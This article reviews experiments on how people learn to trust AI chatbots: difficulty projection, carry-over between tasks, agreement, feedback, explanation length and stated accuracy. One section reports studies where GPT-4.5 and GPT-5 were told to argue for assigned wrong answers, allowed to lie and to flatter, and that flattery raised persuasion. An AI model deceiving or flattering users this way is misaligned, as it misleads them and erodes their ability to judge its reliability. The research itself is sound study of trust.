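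To test the idea, Dreyfuss and Raux needed questions whose difficulty for people did not predict an AI's errors. They collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty as the share of online adult participants who got it wrong. In August 2023 they gave the problems to ChatGPT 3.5, which got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person. It failed about a fifth of the problems whether people found them easy or hard.

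In December 2023, other participants estimated the probability that ChatGPT, or a randomly chosen person, had solved particular problems. The analysis of these first estimates covered 911 people who were asked about ChatGPT and 222 who were asked about a person. People put ChatGPT's chances at about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, although its actual accuracy barely varied. For every 10-point rise in human difficulty, estimates fell by about 3 points for ChatGPT and 7 for a person.

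The average estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, almost exactly right, but only because opposite errors cancelled out, as in the problem described earlier. People overrated ChatGPT on easy problems and underrated it on hard ones. A user with these beliefs would check its work on the hard problems, where checking takes the most effort, and let errors through on the easy ones.

The next part of the experiment tested what people infer from one outcome. Participants estimated ChatGPT's chances of solving a hard problem, saw whether it had solved a different problem, and then re-estimated its chances on the first. The problem whose result they saw was either very easy (fewer than 10% of people got it wrong) or very hard (around 80% got it wrong). The analysis covered 809 people in the AI group.

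Participants raised their estimates of ChatGPT more after it succeeded on a hard problem than after it succeeded on an easy one. Each additional 10 points of human difficulty added 1.6 points to the increase, or about 13 points between the hard and easy problems in the experiment. Participants also lowered their estimates more after a failure on an easy problem than after a failure on a hard one, but that difference works out to only about 5 points. Both effects were larger when participants judged a person instead of ChatGPT.

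The failures are arguably better evidence for the ability model, even though the effect was smaller. Participants were always predicting performance on a hard problem, so, as Dreyfuss and Raux note, they might have given more weight to a hard success because it was on a similar problem. Similarity cannot explain why an easy failure lowered estimates more than a hard one, because the easy problem was less like the one they were predicting. If people also weigh similarity, it would widen the gap between hard and easy successes and narrow the gap between hard and easy failures, which is what the researchers found.

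These results support the hypothesis that some outcomes are more informative than others. Distorted memory cannot explain the results, because participants considered only one outcome and gave their new estimate immediately.

### From one hard success to using AI for everything

Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that someone who projects completely might never correct these beliefs, even after seeing enough easy and hard answers to compare them directly. If such a person sees an AI outperform humans on hard problems, they conclude that it is more able than humans and must outperform them on easy problems too. If they see it do worse than humans on easy problems, they conclude that it is less able and shouldn't be used for anything. Someone reasoning this way can't settle on using the AI only for hard problems, even when that is the best policy.

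An experiment in August 2024 tested a weaker version of this prediction. Participants saw 60 math problems, half at grade-school level and half at high-school level. They delegated each problem to an AI or a randomly chosen person, then learned whether the solver they chose had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of the problems at each level, while people solved 78% of the easier problems and 23% of the harder ones. At the end, participants chose who would solve ten more problems at each level.

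The best policy was to use people for the easier problems and the AI for the harder ones, with an expected score of 14.4 out of 20. Using the AI for everything would score 13.2, and using people for everything 10.1.

For 59 participants, the AI had a name, Morgan, and a human-like logo, and its example answers appeared as if someone were typing them. The other 58 saw a "black box" described without any human terms. The researchers expected the human-like version to encourage projection. Of the people who saw that version, 34% chose the AI for everything and 55% chose the best policy, compared with 15% and 73% of those who saw the black box.

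The groups are small, and the difference in over-adoption is roughly 20 people against 9. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black box also reduced over-adoption, but people did not make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants misjudged which problems people found harder, because the problems did not yet have school-level labels. The black box also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, but the difference in over-adoption remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

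Even with the human-like AI, a majority chose the best policy, so most participants either did not project completely or had seen enough results to overcome the tendency. Coloured borders marked the two kinds of problem, and participants learned the outcome of every choice. Chatbot users rarely have either of these aids to learning. The experiment varied the AI's appearance and kept its successes the same, so it shows that appearance affected what people concluded from the AI's record, but projection is only the likely reason.

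### When a parenting chatbot misunderstands

Dreyfuss and Raux studied the idea outside mathematics in July and August 2024 using Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches a parent's question to one in a stored set and displays an answer that humans have checked. When it fails, it usually gives good advice about something the parent did not ask about.

Some of these mistakes look more human than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat is useless but understandable. An answer about the best brand of baby food is equally useless but much stranger. The researchers found five pairs of real conversations like this. Other parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally unhelpful, but one misunderstanding as more reasonable.

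Each of 905 current or expectant parents read three helpful answers from a chatbot, then two unhelpful ones. One group saw stranger mistakes in the unhelpful answers than the other did. Both groups lost trust, but the drop was 75% larger in the group that saw the stranger mistakes. At the end, 39% of that group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the group that saw the stranger mistakes (about 6 people) used the chatbot, compared with 3.3% of the other group (about 15).

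Both groups judged the same chatbot after the same number of successes and failures, so the difference in trust cannot reflect a difference in its accuracy. However, the study varied the failures, so it supports the general idea that people judge an AI by human standards, but only the mathematics experiment directly tested whether hard successes impress people more.

### Does human difficulty predict the errors of newer models?

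ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, so its results are weak evidence of where current models fail. If the questions that are hard for people were also hard for newer models, projection would be a reasonable guide and an impressive success would deserve extra weight.

There is little direct evidence, and the most recent comes from Dutch word puzzles. *The Shared Word* (2026) sorted the puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct and found that models generally did better on puzzles that more people got right. But GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human judgments were wrong. A user who saw it solve one of those would probably be very impressed, even though such successes were fairly common for this model.

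Even when models do worse on questions that people find hard, success on a hard question is stronger evidence of ability only if it distinguishes good models from poor ones better than success on an easy question does. The puzzle results for some smaller models make it possible to check whether it does.

| Model | Hardest puzzles solved | Easiest puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 17.8% | 46.8% |
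| GEITje 7B Ultra | 5.0% | 25.1% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 3.5% | 8.2% |

If an unnamed model is either Aya or GEITje, a success on a hard puzzle is stronger evidence for Aya than a success on an easy one, favouring it by 3.6 to 1 rather than 1.9 to 1. Between Aya and Mistral, the ratios are 5.1 to 1 for a hard puzzle and 5.7 to 1 for an easy one, so the hard success is slightly weaker evidence. These ratios are rough because there are so few hard puzzles, but they suggest that the ability model describes some pairs of models much better than others.

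Other research also finds differences between what people and AI find difficult. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) describes a Japanese quiz question that 67% of people answered correctly but GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, often got wrong. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that grade short answers, found that how well human graders agreed with one another did not reliably predict how well language models agreed with them. This is only indirect evidence, because disagreement between graders is a different kind of difficulty from people getting a question wrong.

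Users also can't count on a chatbot to tell them how impressive its success was. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that language models are poor at estimating which questions students find difficult, and that larger models are not reliably better.

This limited evidence suggests that how hard a task is for people only partly predicts how well a model will do on it. How much users should rely on human difficulty probably varies by subject and by model. As models become able to solve most problems that people find hard, success on any one of them should become less informative, because even the weaker models will solve it.

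### How far one success spreads

The ability model covers questions within one subject, but the woman extended her trust from inheritance tax to painkillers. That would be reasonable if chatbots that are good at tax also tend to be good at medicines, since an answer about one would then be some evidence about the other.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied such inferences in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). According to Dreyfuss and Raux, they found that people generalised from a language model's performance in one subject to some others but not all, for example from mathematics to physics but not to literature. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that this is because people expect ability in mathematics to go with ability in physics more than with ability in literature. They also report the study's finding that people's predictions could be inaccurate, especially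 for larger models.

A newer experiment found that trust also carries over between tasks that seem to have little in common. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 American adults used one simulated AI assistant to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. The researchers wrote its answers in advance so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each participant did ten trials of each task, in varying order, for 7,200 trials in total.

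On each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the AI's answer and the correct one. Before each task and after every trial, they estimated the probability that the AI would be right next time. This made it possible to compare their final estimate for one task with their first estimate for the next.

Participants whose final estimate of the AI's accuracy on one task was 10 points higher began the next task with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, depending on the statistical method. Someone who finished the first task believing that the AI was 90% accurate would therefore start the next about 12 to 16 points higher than someone who finished at 50%. Participants also took the change of task into account, adjusting their expectations upwards more for travel and pictures than for grammar.

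Some people give high ratings to everything, which would make the two estimates rise together even if nothing carried over. The researchers' main analysis tried to adjust for such differences between people. The AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted the next starting estimate, as long as the analysis left out participants' own earlier estimates. The researchers randomized the order of tasks, so a general habit of giving high ratings cannot explain this result, which makes it more convincing evidence of carry-over. But the AI's accuracy was always lowest on grammar and highest on pictures, so the experiment can't completely separate the effect of accuracy from that of the task itself.

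Biswas and colleagues expect a rational user to start afresh with each new task, so they count any carry-over as irrational. That standard seems too strict, because participants had just seen how well the same assistant performed and could not have known that the researchers had set its accuracy separately for each task. Carry-over did mislead them in this study, since the accuracies were fixed at 30%, 60% and 90% and anyone who had just seen the best performance was bound to see a worse one next. Whether it misleads users of real chatbots depends on how closely a chatbot's accuracy on one task correlates with its accuracy on another.

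For the woman with the tablets, the results suggest a modest effect. If the tax answer raised her estimate for hard tax questions by 13 points more than an easy success would have, and 30% of that difference carried over to medicines, her estimate for the painkiller question would be about 4 points higher than after an easy success. This is only a rough illustration, because the figures come from two quite different experiments. Still, 4 points could stop her calling the pharmacist if her estimate was already close to the level at which she would act without checking. No experiment seems to have tested this directly by varying the difficulty of a success in one task and then measuring trust in another.

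### People whose estimates do not move

The same experiment also gives reason to doubt that a single success usually changes trust much. Biswas and colleagues found that, on average, participants changed their estimates about half as much as Bayes' rule implied. To work out how firmly participants held their starting beliefs, the researchers had asked what they would think after one right answer and after one wrong one. If someone starts at 70% and holds that belief as firmly as if it came from ten earlier answers, one wrong answer should lower the estimate to 7/11, or about 64%. Moving half as far would leave it at about 67%.

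*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, August 2026) reanalyses these data, so it is not independent evidence. It shows that the average describes very few individual responses, because it combines many unchanged estimates with a smaller number of substantial changes. In 67.3% of trials, participants did not change their estimate at all. When they did change it, they moved on average by about 95% of what Bayes' rule implied. That figure excludes the trials with no change, so it does not show that people are good at updating.

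Participants were more likely to change their estimate when the outcome was further from what they expected. That fits the idea that a surprising success can affect trust when a routine one does not. However, when outcomes were equally far from expectations, people were slightly less likely to react if the AI was right than if it was wrong.

People's beliefs can change even when the estimates they report do not. Someone with an estimate of 80%, held as firmly as in the previous example, should raise it only to 9/11, or about 82%, after a correct answer, and many people would not bother to move a slider by 2 points. Others may have grown tired of answering the same question after every trial. Biswas and colleagues say that their data cannot distinguish these possibilities from a real failure to learn.

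Some participants never changed their estimates of the AI's accuracy between trials in any of the three tasks. They had seen outcomes as far from their expectations as everyone else had, and their starting estimates were about as inaccurate, off by roughly 30 points on average. By the end of each task, the average error had fallen to 21 points among people who changed their estimates at least once, but was still about 30 points among those who never did.

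## What chatbot users count as a success when no one reveals the answer

Suppose the chatbot told the woman with the tablets that the painkiller was safe, and she took it and felt fine. She will probably remember this as a second success, after the tax question, but feeling fine is weak evidence that the advice was right. Taking the painkiller with her tablets might have raised her blood pressure without her noticing, or it might harm only a few of the people who try it. In most of the experiments above, participants learned the correct answer after the advice (ground-truth feedback), whereas chatbot users often have to judge an answer by how it looks.

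### A record of apparent successes

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why feedback may be rare in ordinary use. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know, so they have trouble spotting errors. The results of financial, dietary or career advice can take a long time to appear. Many results also have several causes, so a failed job application does not show that the chatbot's advice was bad. Some questions about history, politics or relationships never get a decisive answer.

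Users who miss errors can remember a chatbot as much more accurate than it is. Suppose 45 of the woman's 60 answers are right, and she notices only 3 of the 15 errors, including the closed museum. If she counts everything else as a success, she will remember 57 successes in 60, or 95%, when the chatbot's accuracy is 75%. If she also noticed one error in five from a chatbot that was right only half the time, it would seem right 90% of the time. A difference of 25 percentage points in accuracy would look to her like 5. Asking more questions would not correct her impression, because she would miss the same share of errors among the new answers.

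When no one reveals the answer, a user who wants to do better than guess whether the chatbot was right needs a sign that is more common in right answers than in wrong ones. She might look at whether the answer matches what she already thought, or at how long, fluent, confident or flattering it is.

### Agreement with the user's own view

Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, explain when agreement is a good guide to accuracy. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the user is right with probability *a*, the advisor is right with probability *b*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

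agreement rate = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

| User's own accuracy | Agreement with an advisor who is 60% accurate | Agreement with an advisor who is 90% accurate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 70% | 54% | 66% | 12 points |
| 90% | 58% | 82% | 24 points |

The more accurate advisor agrees with the user more often, as long as the user does better than chance. But a user who is guessing learns nothing about the advisor from agreement, which is a serious limitation for people who ask about things they don't know. Agreement is more informative on open-ended questions, because independent errors rarely match. Even then, a user with no answer of her own has nothing to compare with the advisor's.

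Users can learn more from an advisor's agreement if they consider how sure they are of their own answers. If a well-calibrated user is 80% sure of her answer to a two-option question and the advisor disagrees, there is a 20% chance that the advisor is right. If she is only 55% sure, the chance is 45%, so the disagreement should lower her trust much less. Pescetelli and Yeung call this the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. Users can even use it to discover that an advisor is more accurate than they are, because a good advisor will agree with them most consistently on the questions where they are most confident.

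Pescetelli and Yeung tested these ideas on 46 volunteers, who repeatedly judged which of two boxes contained more dots. Participants gave a first answer, heard advice from one of four simulated advisors with recorded human voices, and answered again. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers. Overall, participants trusted the more accurate advisors more and changed their answers more in response to them. Feedback made no reliable difference. But among those without feedback, the difference in trust ratings fell just short of statistical significance. These participants also had about 100 pieces of advice from each advisor to learn from, and they were right about 70% of the time on their own.

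### When the user and the advisor make the same mistakes

Agreement can mislead users if the advisor's errors are not independent of their own. In a second experiment with 46 people, Pescetelli and Yeung controlled how often each advisor agreed with participants when they were right and when they were wrong. The table assumes that a participant gets 7 out of 10 answers right. Its last column shows how likely the participant is to be right when the advisor agrees.

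| Advisor | Agrees when participant is right (of 7) | Agrees when participant is wrong (of 3) | Advisor's accuracy | Agreement rate | Participant's chance of being right, given agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, often agrees | 6.5 | 1.5 | 80% | 80% | 81% |
| Accurate, agrees less | 5.5 | 0.5 | 80% | 60% | 92% |
| Inaccurate, often agrees | 5.5 | 2.5 | 60% | 80% | 69% |
| Inaccurate, agrees less | 4.5 | 1.5 | 60% | 60% | 75% |

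The advisor in the third row shares the participant's mistakes, so its agreement should slightly lower the participant's confidence, from 70% to 69%. Yet without feedback, people's trust ratings rose with agreement and did not measurably depend on accuracy. Their answers were somewhat more sensitive to accuracy, shifting more in response to accurate advice, but agreement had a larger effect. With feedback, accuracy affected trust much more than agreement did, but people still preferred advisors who agreed with them.

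Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found a similar effect with simulated AI advice. They asked 301 online workers to predict whether people at speed-dating events wanted to meet their dates again. The first 20 cases were ones that people in a pilot study had felt sure about. In these cases, the model matched the majority's prediction 40%, 70% or 100% of the time, depending on the group, but it was right in 14 of the 20 for every group. Participants got no feedback. In ten further cases, where all groups saw the same advice, people in the high-agreement group switched to the model's answer more often than those in the low-agreement group. They relied on it more whether it was right or wrong.

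The model that always agreed with the majority was arguably the least useful, because it made the same six mistakes as most people. When it agreed with someone who gave the majority's answers, that person had only a 70% chance of being right. The model that agreed least matched the majority in only eight cases, but both were right in all eight, so the same person could have relied completely on its agreement.

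In another experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin revealed the model's overall accuracy after the first 20 cases. How often people had agreed with the model then had no clear effect on how much they relied on it. In a third experiment, people's confidence also mattered. When they disagreed with the model on cases they felt sure about, they relied on it less if they had mostly agreed with it on other cases they felt sure about, but not if they had mostly agreed on cases they were unsure about.

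Agreement also affects which advisor people consult. Jaquiery and Yeung ran nine experiments between September 2018 and June 2020 for *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*. In these, 360 people got to know two simulated advisors and then chose between them. When one advisor was more accurate and the other agreed with them more often, people who received feedback overwhelmingly chose the accurate one. Without feedback, their preferences varied widely. A user who picks a chatbot because it agrees with her will then see fewer of the disagreements that might have exposed her errors or the chatbot's.

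A model's outputs can also seem to confirm each other. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that people relied more on an AI system when its analyses of different kinds of input agreed, although this agreement was unrelated to whether the system was right. Such analyses can come from a single model and share its errors. If a user asks the same chatbot a question twice, the two answers can share errors in much the same way.

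### Advisors that are always right or always wrong

Jones and colleagues' experiments provide the most direct evidence on whether people can learn how reliable a chatbot is from conversation alone. In Experiment 1, 123 students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions by text with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from February 2025, which argued for answers the researchers had assigned. On the first four questions, the assigned answer was always right, right half the time or never right, depending on the group. On the fifth, the model always argued against the participant's first answer and was right about half the time in every group. After each conversation, participants answered the question again and learned the correct answer.

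Experiment 2 was the same except that its 128 students received no feedback. In Experiment 3, registered in May 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and to have a conversation or see a one-line hint. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the model always argued for a wrong answer. For Experiment 4, registered in August 2025, they recruited American adults online and compared GPT-5 with human advisors. The table shows how often participants chose the advisor's answer to the fifth question.

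| Experiment | Advice | Feedback | Advisor always right before | Right half the time before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conversation with GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Conversation with GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Conversation with GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Conversation with GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
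| 3 | One-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 | Conversation with GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Conversation with a person | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

People relied more on a model that had been right when they received feedback, but without feedback, a model that had been wrong all four times was about as persuasive as one that had always been right. In Experiment 3, the always-wrong model led 48% to 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it is not evidence that errors make a chatbot more persuasive.

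Even with feedback, 61% of students in Experiment 1 followed a model that had just been wrong four times. They may still have taken its record into account. Their average confidence on the fifth question was equivalent to about a 60% chance of being right. A student with a uniform prior would have put the model's accuracy at 17% after four misses and kept their own answer. But a student who had started at 80%, with as much confidence as if they had seen ten earlier answers, would have put it at 8/14, or 57%, making the choice nearly a toss-up. Students had also just heard an argument for the model's answer, which may have convinced them whatever they thought of its record.

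Students' trust followed the model's record, but this did not help them tell right advice from wrong. When the previously reliable model argued for a wrong answer to the fifth question in Experiment 1, it persuaded students 96% of the time. Across all groups, 51% of students had the right answer to that question before the conversation and 47% had it afterwards.

### Why experience without feedback taught so little

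Pescetelli and Yeung's participants could use agreement as a cue, but the design of these experiments removed it. Students had answered two of the first four questions confidently and correctly and the other two confidently and incorrectly. The always-right model agreed with their correct answers and the always-wrong model with their incorrect ones, so each agreed on two questions and disagreed on two. To students without feedback, both models seemed much the same. Outside the laboratory, a user who knows something about the subject would usually find that a good chatbot agreed with her more often than a bad one. Experiments 2 and 3 show how badly people do when agreement is useless, so they may underestimate what such a user could learn.

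Students still resisted many of the model's wrong answers. During the first four conversations of the no-feedback groups in Experiment 3, the model persuaded students who had disagreed with it 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. Yet how much they relied on it for the fifth question did not measurably depend on whether it had been right before. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. If chatbot users do the same, they may not remember the answers they reject as failures by the chatbot.

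Resistance to wrong answers also depended on confidence. In an analysis of all four experiments, true claims had an advantage over false ones of only about 1 percentage point when participants were 50% confident in their first answer, and about 17 points when they were 90% confident. Participants felt at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers, and 45% of those were wrong. Confidence therefore gives limited protection against wrong answers, particularly for people who consult a chatbot because they are unsure.

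### Whether trust rises after successes

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. But in Experiment 1, the always-right model persuaded 80% of the students who disagreed with it on the first question and 95% on the fourth.

The same learning rule can produce both patterns. Under a delta rule with a learning rate of 0.2, an initial estimate of 80% rises to 92% after four hits or falls to 33% after four misses. Trust that starts high has little room to rise, so a small gain after successes does not show that people disregard them.

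In the planned test in Experiment 4, persuasion by an always-right GPT-5 rose from 83% on the first question to 90% on the last, but the increase was not significant. Jones and colleagues point out that this comparison was unfair because the advice was true more often on the first question than on the last, and true claims were easier to accept. A fairer comparison showed a statistically significant rise from 74% to 90%, although another version of the analysis gave a borderline result.

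The best evidence that confirmed successes build trust comes from Experiment 3, where persuasion rates were well below the maximum. The always-right model persuaded 67% of students who had received feedback and 38% of those who had not. With about 50 students in each group, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Students also learned from the feedback that two of their own confident answers had been wrong, which may have made them more willing to defer. But students in the always-wrong group learned the same thing and became less willing to follow the model, so a loss of self-confidence cannot be the whole explanation.

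These percentages are not estimates of how often ordinary chatbots mislead people, because the researchers instructed the models to persuade participants of the assigned answer, allowed them to lie, and told GPT-4.5 to build rapport. An ordinary chatbot isn't instructed to defend its mistakes and may correct itself when a user objects. The participants also earned nothing for being right and had only five short conversations. The contrast between feedback and no feedback in Experiment 3 is more likely to hold elsewhere, because both groups faced the same persuasive model. Only further tests could show whether it holds for newer models and longer use.

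### The same record from a person

In Experiment 4, a perfect record helped GPT-5 much more than it helped human advisors. GPT-5 persuaded 90% of participants after always being right and 55% after being right half the time, while human advisors persuaded 51% and 45%. The researchers did not tell participants whether their advisor was a person or an AI, but 94% of those who spoke to GPT-5 identified it correctly. On the first question, before any advisor had a record, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, while human advisors persuaded 50%.

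Participants seem to have noticed when human advisors were reliable, since they estimated similar error rates for always-right people and always-right models. But reliability raised ratings only for the models. One reason may be that the human advisors argued badly. They were other participants defending answers the researchers had assigned, and about half the time they had first chosen the opposite answer. Even when arguing for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. A right answer with a bad explanation looks like luck, so participants may reasonably have given it less credit. A human advisor who understood the subject, such as an accountant, might benefit from a good record as much as GPT-5 did.

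### Length, confidence and flattery

GPT-5's messages were also about four times as long as the human advisors' (a median of 237 characters versus 56). The experiment did not vary length separately, but Steyvers and colleagues did. They showed 301 Americans answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now out of date. Each participant saw 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

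With the models' normal explanations, participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.59 to 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' internal confidence, measured from the probabilities they assigned to their answers, scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. This internal confidence therefore contained information about the models' errors that their explanations did not convey.

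Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models got only 50% to 63% right, so even someone with a sound idea of their usual accuracy would have been too optimistic. The choice of questions does less to explain why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because that ability does not depend on their average estimate. Participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were not clearly better at judging GPT-3.5's answers.

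Steyvers and colleagues instructed the models to write long explanations, short ones, or only the answer with a statement of confidence. GPT-3.5's median long explanation had 115 words and its median short one had 34. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with a score of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for none. If users treat length as a sign of quality, a chatbot that always writes long answers will seem to succeed whether or not it is right.

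Statements such as "I am sure" and "I am not sure" strongly affected participants' confidence. Relying on this wording would be sensible if it matched the model's chance of being right. When the researchers analysed only cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates were closer to the truth and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Their own final answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they rarely knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

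A model's expressed confidence is an imperfect guide to its accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a range of commercially available models and found that their confidence exceeds their accuracy on average. An overconfident model can still be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, so users should not ignore its confidence. But users who take that confidence at face value will expect too many right answers.

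Flattery may also make an answer seem better than it is. Across four experiments by Jones and colleagues, a model that flattered the participant in its first message had 2.5 times the odds of persuading someone who had disagreed with it. The analysis controlled for how the participant opened the conversation, including whether they expressed disagreement, but the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so something else about those conversations could explain the link. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 flattered participants in 40% of conversations and GPT-5 in 8%.

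### How well people think they did with AI

Someone who mistakes a chatbot's wrong answers for right ones will probably also overrate the work they do with it. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes two experiments published in October 2025. About 500 people solved logic problems from the American law school admission test, and half of them used ChatGPT. Those using ChatGPT did better but overestimated how well they had done, even though the researchers offered extra pay for assessing themselves accurately. People who knew more about AI were more overconfident. Most users rarely sent more than one prompt per question, and they often pasted in the problem and accepted the answer.

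People also overrate themselves without AI, so these results don't show that ChatGPT caused all the overconfidence. But when people copy a chatbot's answers, their estimates of their own scores largely reflect how accurate they think the chatbot is.

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeing a model's reasoning would help. The study gave 559 people ten similar problems and showed each person either the AI's answer alone, its full reasoning followed by the answer, or the answer with a summary of the reasoning beside it. The summary made people trust the AI more and enjoy using it more, but didn't improve their performance. Full reasoning from one openly available model made performance worse. All three groups substantially overestimated how well they had done.

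Finding the AI pleasant helped explain people's overestimates statistically, but trusting it did not. Fernandes and colleagues think the reason is fluency, the ease of taking something in, which makes people feel they have understood it or done it well. If so, a smooth conversation could leave someone remembering a success before they have any evidence that the answer was right.

### The reasons users give

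Interviews, diaries and surveys can show which experiences people believe made them trust a chatbot, but people may be wrong about the causes. In Lu and Yin's first experiment, the models were equally accurate, but people relied more on a model because it agreed with them more often. They also rated it as more accurate, competent and reliable. If an interviewer had asked why they relied on it, many would probably have said that it was usually right.

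What people say about an advisor can also differ from how they use it. Students in Jones and colleagues' first experiment rated the always-wrong model's reliability 2.5 out of 7 on average, but 61% followed it on the last question. In the second experiment, students without feedback thought the always-right model had made fewer errors than the others, but were no more likely to follow it. Pescetelli and Yeung found the opposite pattern in participants without feedback, whose answers reflected the advisors' accuracy to some extent while their ratings did not measurably do so. A survey of trust could therefore overstate or understate how well users distinguish accurate advisors from inaccurate ones.

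In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023), 118 Berkeley students answered multiple-choice questions with advice from GPT-3.5 in April 2023. Zhang told some students that the advice came from an AI chatbot and others that it came from an expert. Among those told it came from a chatbot, students who reported more experience with chatbots gave the advice more weight, by about 5 percentage points for each step on a scale of past use. Experience made no significant difference among those told it came from an expert. Using chatbots may have made students more trusting, or more trusting students may have been more likely to use chatbots.

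Students learned the correct answer after each question, so Zhang could also examine how they responded to the advisor's record during the experiment. For every 10 points that record added to the AI chatbot's estimated accuracy, students gave its advice about 6 points more weight. They would still have scored better by trusting it more. To find out whether everyday use has a similar effect, researchers would need to follow people from their first weeks with a chatbot and record which answers they checked, what they found, and how their reliance changed afterwards.

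## Whether an overall accuracy record improves trust

Chatbot users rarely learn which answers were right, and they may judge the chatbot by the few cases that stood out. An obvious remedy is to show them how often it has been right. This record can take several forms, each giving the user different information.

| Form of record | What the woman with the tablets would see | What she could learn from it |
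|---|---|---|
| Stated accuracy | A notice that the chatbot answered 87% of a set of test questions correctly | Its average on someone else's questions |
| Running total | A counter that now stands at 45 right out of 60 | Its average on her own questions |
| Visible history | A row of 60 ticks and crosses, in order | Also whether its accuracy is changing |
| Ground-truth feedback | The correct answer, soon after each piece of advice | Also which answers were wrong, and whether she would have done better herself |

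Users who get ground-truth feedback could work out the AI's overall accuracy only by remembering or writing down every result. Evidence that feedback helps therefore doesn't show that stating an overall accuracy figure helps.

### Stated accuracy against observed accuracy

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three online experiments with 3,793 people in total. Participants predicted whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their own. The models were small classifiers built for this one task, so the results apply only indirectly to chatbots.

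In the first experiment, 1,994 people made 40 predictions each. The researchers gave some of them no information about the model's accuracy. They told others that it had been right for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in a large data set, and repeated the figure with every prediction. Participants got no feedback on individual predictions and saw no running total. Their only feedback came after 20 cases, when a screen showed their own score and the model's, which was always 80%.

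Before the summary, people who had read a high accuracy figure switched to the model's answer more often. Nearly all the significant differences were between people who had read 90% or 95% and everyone else. People who had read 60% or 70% behaved much like those who had read nothing, perhaps because they would have assumed a figure in that range anyway. Before the summary, the stated figure explained 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched, and afterward it explained 1.4%. For self-reported trust, the share fell from 4.9% to 0.8%. Paying some participants 10 cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference.

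A stated figure would also matter less over time to users who reason carefully. Suppose two users start with an estimate of 60% and give it the weight of ten cases, then give the stated figure the weight of another ten. A stated 90% raises one user's estimate to 15/20, or 75%, while a stated 60% leaves the other's at 60%. If both then see the model get 16 out of 20 right, their estimates become 31/40 (77.5%) and 28/40 (70%). The gap between them has halved without either user making a mistake.

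In the second experiment, 757 people read that a model's accuracy was either 60% or 90%. The model then got either 11 or all 20 of the first 20 cases right. After a perfect score, people who had read 90% relied on the model more than those who had read 60%, but after a score of 11 the difference was not significant. In the third experiment, with 1,042 people and stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, the stated accuracy affected how much people relied on the model even after a score of 11. Yin and colleagues suspect that the gap between 60% and 90% was too small for the second experiment to detect an effect.

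These lingering effects are harder to justify. A model that is right 60% of the time would get 20 out of 20 about once in 27,000 attempts, and one that is right 90% of the time would get 11 or fewer about once in 17,000. Anyone who saw such a score had good reason to think the stated accuracy figure did not apply to these cases. The constant reminders may have kept that figure in people's minds.

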